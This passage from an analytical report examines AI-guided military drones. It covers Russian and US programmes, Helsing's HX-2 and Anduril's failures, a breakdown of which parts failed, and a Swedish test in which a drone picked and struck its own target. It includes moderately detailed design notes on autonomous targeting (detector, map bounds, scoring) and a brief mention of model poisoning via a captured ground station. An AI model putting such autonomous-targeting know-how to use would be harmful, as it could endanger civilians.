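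Russia plans to reduce some of these weaknesses by 2030. It wants to expand its computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop and raise the number of AI specialists who graduate each year from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500. It also expects to need a million drone specialists. A wartime economy may miss these targets, but they show that Russian planners expect people to be a large part of the cost.

Two of Bondar's findings concern upkeep. Private drone schools update their courses quickly and pass operators' comments to engineers. The companies that have used AI most successfully sell to both civilian and military customers, which gives them more varied data and more chances to retrain their models.

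The Institute for the Study of War had been more sceptical ten months earlier, warning that the Kremlin was centralising control over the volunteers who had produced much of the innovation, and in some cases keeping them away from the front. A state-backed drone centre in occupied Donetsk had reportedly produced cheap, ineffective drones that were vulnerable to jamming. Both assessments may be right if Russia is good at copying what volunteers invent but struggles to innovate without them.

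### The United States: cheap drones and faster rules

The United States is trying to build up the kind of drone industry that Ukraine developed while at war. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Drone Dominance programme, a $1.1 billion effort to expand American drone production and reduce the price of commercial drones for military use.

Both aims concern the purchase price, but upkeep could be a large part of the total. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, the whole budget would buy 220,000 drones. If they all shared the same data, a year of labels at the price of Maven's $24 million contract would add about $110 per drone. If ten manufacturers each needed a contract of that size, the labels would add about $1,100 per drone, more than a fifth of the purchase price. A programme with many competing suppliers therefore has a good reason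 to share labelled images among them, as Ukraine's defence ministry does.

The programme has already standardised another part of the drone, the warhead. Officials reviewed warheads from 17 companies and checked how well they worked with different drones and with the electronic devices that keep a warhead from exploding too early. The five winners received only $10,000 in prize money, but the programme will list their designs as "preferred munitions" for its drone makers. This should save each maker from developing its own warhead. It may also improve reliability more than another round of model training would, since charges failed to explode in about 10% of the sorties that Jajcay recorded in Ukraine.

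One of the winners, Kraken Kinetics, supplied the warheads for a test at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026. Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that a single operator used three drones to destroy three targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes. Software from the company Auterion handled navigation, kept the drones out of one another's way and guided them to their targets, according to Defense and Munitions.

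This division of work is close to Ukraine's, except that one person controls several drones. Three hits out of three is a good result, but the true hit rate could still be as low as about 29%. The account also comes from Auterion.

The Pentagon has relaxed some of its rules to get drones to units faster. In a July 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reclassified small drones as consumables and let officers at the level of colonel buy and test them. Two months earlier, he had ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff by about half. A 2019 law still bars the armed forces from buying drones with Chinese-made cameras, radios or flight controllers. The law makes it harder to hide something in those parts, but it also raises the price of drones.

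For a cheap drone whose target a person has chosen, faster approval is probably worthwhile. Units spend less time with an outdated model, and a crash on a test range costs little. But a colonel's unit can't easily assemble the thousands of labelled pictures needed to notice that an update has made a detector slightly worse in winter. With a smaller central testing office, more of these faults may reach the field, where they put crews and bystanders at risk. SABER, the programme for attacking AI-enabled systems, covers only a small part of this gap in testing.

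### Buying the software apart from the aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force buys their autonomy software separately from the airframe. If the software becomes outdated, the Air Force can in principle replace it and keep the aircraft, which may stay in service for many years.

A common standard for connecting software to aircraft makes integration cheaper. Suppose a force has three types of aircraft and one program from each of four suppliers. Without a standard, fitting every program to every type of aircraft takes 3 × 4 = 12 separate jobs. With one, the force fits each type of aircraft and each program to the standard once, which takes 3 + 4 = 7 jobs.

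The saving doesn't extend to testing. A program that flies one aircraft safely may handle another badly, so a force that wants to use every combination still has to test all 12. It also has to work out who is responsible when an aircraft fails, because the airframe company and the software company can blame each other.

The US Navy is developing its own collaborative combat aircraft. *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), from NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, reports a second successful demonstration of autonomous aircraft working together, held in California on 11 December 2025. The Navy used the BQM-177A, a jet normally used as a practice target. Testing on the target jet lets engineers find mistakes before the combat aircraft exists, and losing one is presumably much cheaper than losing a combat aircraft. However, the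 final aircraft will probably carry other sensors and fly differently, so the software will need new tests.

Germany has gone further and taken ownership of some of the code. In November 2026, the defence company Helsing gave the German procurement office, BAAINBw, the source code for the first release of MissionOSBw. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes MissionOSBw as state-owned software at the core of the country's uncrewed combat aircraft project.

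State ownership of the source code protects Germany against the kind of trouble that Project Maven had when its contractors left, because another supplier could continue the work. To maintain a neural network, however, the new supplier would also need the weights, the training images, a good set of test images, and engineers who understand them. Owning the code also makes the procurement office a target for theft by foreign intelligence services.

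### Helsing's HX-2 in Ukraine

Helsing's strike drones are the best-documented case of an expensive AI-guided drone being used on the front line. In 2024, the company agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 drones, which it made with a Ukrainian partner, and it delivered about half. According to a German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025, about 40% of the delivered drones were still in Ukraine's inventory, which would be about 800. Ukrainian critics considered the HF-1 too expensive and ineffective, Kyiv Post reports, and the parties were changing the contract to supply the newer HX-2 instead.

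The German government pays for Helsing's drones, so Ukrainian units don't have to buy them. But crews still spend time and put themselves in danger to carry, launch and defend a drone that may not work. This probably explains why so many HF-1s could sit in storage.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders. The article drew on the same presentation and on people familiar with the matter, and it described three problems. Only 25% of the HX-2s launched in one frontline test because of the catapult trouble mentioned earlier. Russian jamming also repeatedly broke the connection with operators, according to RBC-Ukraine. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) notes that some of the AI components meant to let the drone fly autonomously were missing.

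The jamming reports are hard to interpret because of the missing components. If the drones lacked software designed to cope with a broken link, the test can't show whether that software works, though it is still fair evidence about the product Ukraine received. A buyer who pays for autonomy but gets it in a later update bears the losses until then.

Helsing (2026) rejected the report, stating that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, that the drone was approved for frontline use, and that the company was delivering several hundred a month. The German ministry said that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone*. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment. The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because some units could well have wanted the drone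 while the ministry held back on new orders.

A DW reporter later watched a crew use the HX-2 near Pokrovsk. The motor at first failed to start, and the crew had trouble connecting the drone to the ground station. After it took off, clouds moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew gave up. On the next mission, in better weather and without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and recorded the strike on video.

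The software could pick out a target by itself, but the pilot had to confirm the choice before the drone continued on its own. The crew's commander said the software couldn't tell whether a target was already destroyed. Wrecks along a busy road may look much like working trucks, and a drone that attacks a wreck is wasted.

Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. This is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the company's January statement. If "several hundred" means 300 a month, Helsing would have delivered about 1,800 drones from January through June. Either most of them had not flown, or much better data exists than the public has. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate.

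Germany's own forces are moving more cautiously. In November 2026, the procurement office announced that the HX-2 had passed trials with live warheads. A second German drone, Virtus, also passed. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that deliveries and troop training should begin before the end of the year. *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026) adds that firm orders so far cover only the qualification process.

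Buying in stages limits how much Germany can lose on a drone that performs badly. Germany can wait because it is not at war, while Ukraine had to find the faults in combat. The trials are probably a better test of whether the drone launches, reaches its target and explodes than of how it copes with Russian jamming.

### Anduril's tests and combat record

Anduril, an American company that also builds one of the Air Force's first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, has had similar trouble. Reuters reported that two of its Altius drones failed in US Air Force tests in November 2025. One fell uncontrollably from 2.4 km and the other spiraled and crashed, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

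Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone also struggled in Ukraine because of Russian jamming and difficult terrain. The company introduced an improved version, the Ghost X, in late 2023. One crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, and The Defense Post reports that Anduril blamed a rotor.

Anduril's main answer is that it tests quickly and expects things to break, an attitude that gave the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) its headline. This is a good defense of failures in tests, because a fault found on a range does much less harm than one found in combat. It is not a good defense of the Ghost's problems in Ukraine, where crews found the faults while they needed the drone to work.

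Who pays for a failed test depends on the contract. According to Semafor, most defence companies receive money in advance to develop a weapon, while Anduril promised to develop its products first and sell them afterwards. Its investors therefore bear the first losses. Anduril may later have to recover that money through the prices of its successful products, so the government avoids the risk of funding failures but may still pay some of the cost.

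The Altius's combat record is harder to judge. Anduril delivered around 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023 under a $40 million contract. That is about $400,000 each if the contract covered nothing else, or 1,000 times the price of a basic FPV drone. Anduril founder Palmer Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". If the total was $200 million and those 100 drones did all the damage, each destroyed targets worth five times its own price on average. This is possible, but outsiders can't check it without records of the strikes. Taiwan, which received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, declined to tell Reuters how they had performed.

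### Which part failed?

A strike succeeds only if every step works. If L is the chance that the drone launches, R the chance that it reaches the area, G the chance that the guidance hits the target and W the chance that the warhead explodes, then

success rate = L × R × G × W

Suppose L is 25%, as in the HX-2 test, and R, G and W have invented values of 80%, 60% and 90%. The success rate is then 10.8%. Perfect guidance would raise it to only 18%, while a catapult that works 95% of the time would raise it to 41% without any change to the model.

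The table sorts the reported problems by the part that probably caused them.

| Reported problem | Part involved | Would a more accurate model help? |
|---|---|---|
| HX-2: failed launches | Catapult | No |
| HX-2: motor that didn't start | Airframe | No |
| HX-2: touch controls that forced risky manoeuvres | Operator's controls | No |
| HX-2: unstable video and broken links | Radio | Only if the drone can continue without the link |
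| HX-2: limited ability to acquire targets | Camera, model or both | Perhaps |
| HX-2: can't recognise a destroyed target | Model | Yes |
| Ghost: trouble with jamming | Radio | Only if the drone can continue without the link |
| Ghost X: crash in Germany | Rotor | No |
| Altius: two falls during tests | Unclear | Unclear |

Only one of the nine failures was clearly caused by the model. The public record probably understates such failures, because a drone that flies past a camouflaged truck leaves nothing to investigate, whereas a crash leaves a wreck and witnesses. Many of the drones also failed before their vision software could make a mistake.

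Contracts for "AI drones" should require separate results for launch, link, guidance and warhead, so that nobody retrains a model when the launch catapult caused the failure.

### The Swedish drone and its map

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it without a person choosing the target. Amir (2026) reported the test in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, and pointed out that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people.

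People had also defined the mission and pressed the button to start it. Mironov writes that a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never had to intervene. BAE Systems supplied the drone, and the Swedish company Scaleout supplied its AI. BAE didn't mention the strike in its announcement about the event, so the public account may depend heavily on Scaleout.

A map limits how many things the software can get wrong. If there are ρ civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the drone searches an area A, and the model mistakes a share f of them for targets, the expected number of false targets is

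ρ × A × f

With two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and an error rate of 1%, a drone that searches 100 square kilometres will mistake two civilian vehicles for targets on average. If people confine it to one square kilometre, the average falls to 0.02. Making the model 100 times more accurate would have the same effect, but would be far more difficult. The average falls further if people choose a place where no civilians drive.

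The number of target types matters too. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a system that looked for three kinds of vehicle: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The system ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small published detector, on an Nvidia Jetson computer, and scored each detected object to decide which to attack. The paper names a different drone from the one in the September reports, so it may concern another flight.

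Much of the reliability came from simple geometric calculations outside the neural network. The software estimated each target's position from its size in the picture, with errors of up to 5% in a single frame. Averaging many frames, with more weight given to confident detections, brought the estimate to within one or two metres of the true position. When the target disappeared from view, the drone flew to its last known position and searched for it again, so it was less of a problem if the detector sometimes lost a vehicle.

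Speed also mattered in the design. The drone flew at about 20 metres a second, so it moved 60 centimetres in the 30 milliseconds the software needed to process a frame. With a larger model that took ten times as long, it would have moved six metres.

The test did not solve the problem of upkeep. Heavy fog made detection harder, and Scaleout acknowledges that cold, camouflage and new kinds of target will make a fixed model less accurate over time. Its answer is to let each ground station retrain the model on its own footage and share only the changes to the weights, so that every other unit benefits without receiving the sensitive footage. But an enemy who takes control of one ground station might be able to corrupt the model for all of them.

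Weapons could choose their own targets before deep learning. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Its task is narrow in a different way, because it responds to a radar signal and few civilian objects emit anything similar. A vision model has no such clear signal, so the map matters more.

A ranking always puts some object first, even if there is no real target inside the area, so the software needs a minimum score below which it attacks nothing. The map protects people only if both the map and the drone's position reading are correct. False satellite signals could shift the area by several hundred metres, and a school that opened inside the boundary after it was drawn would not be excluded until someone updated the map.
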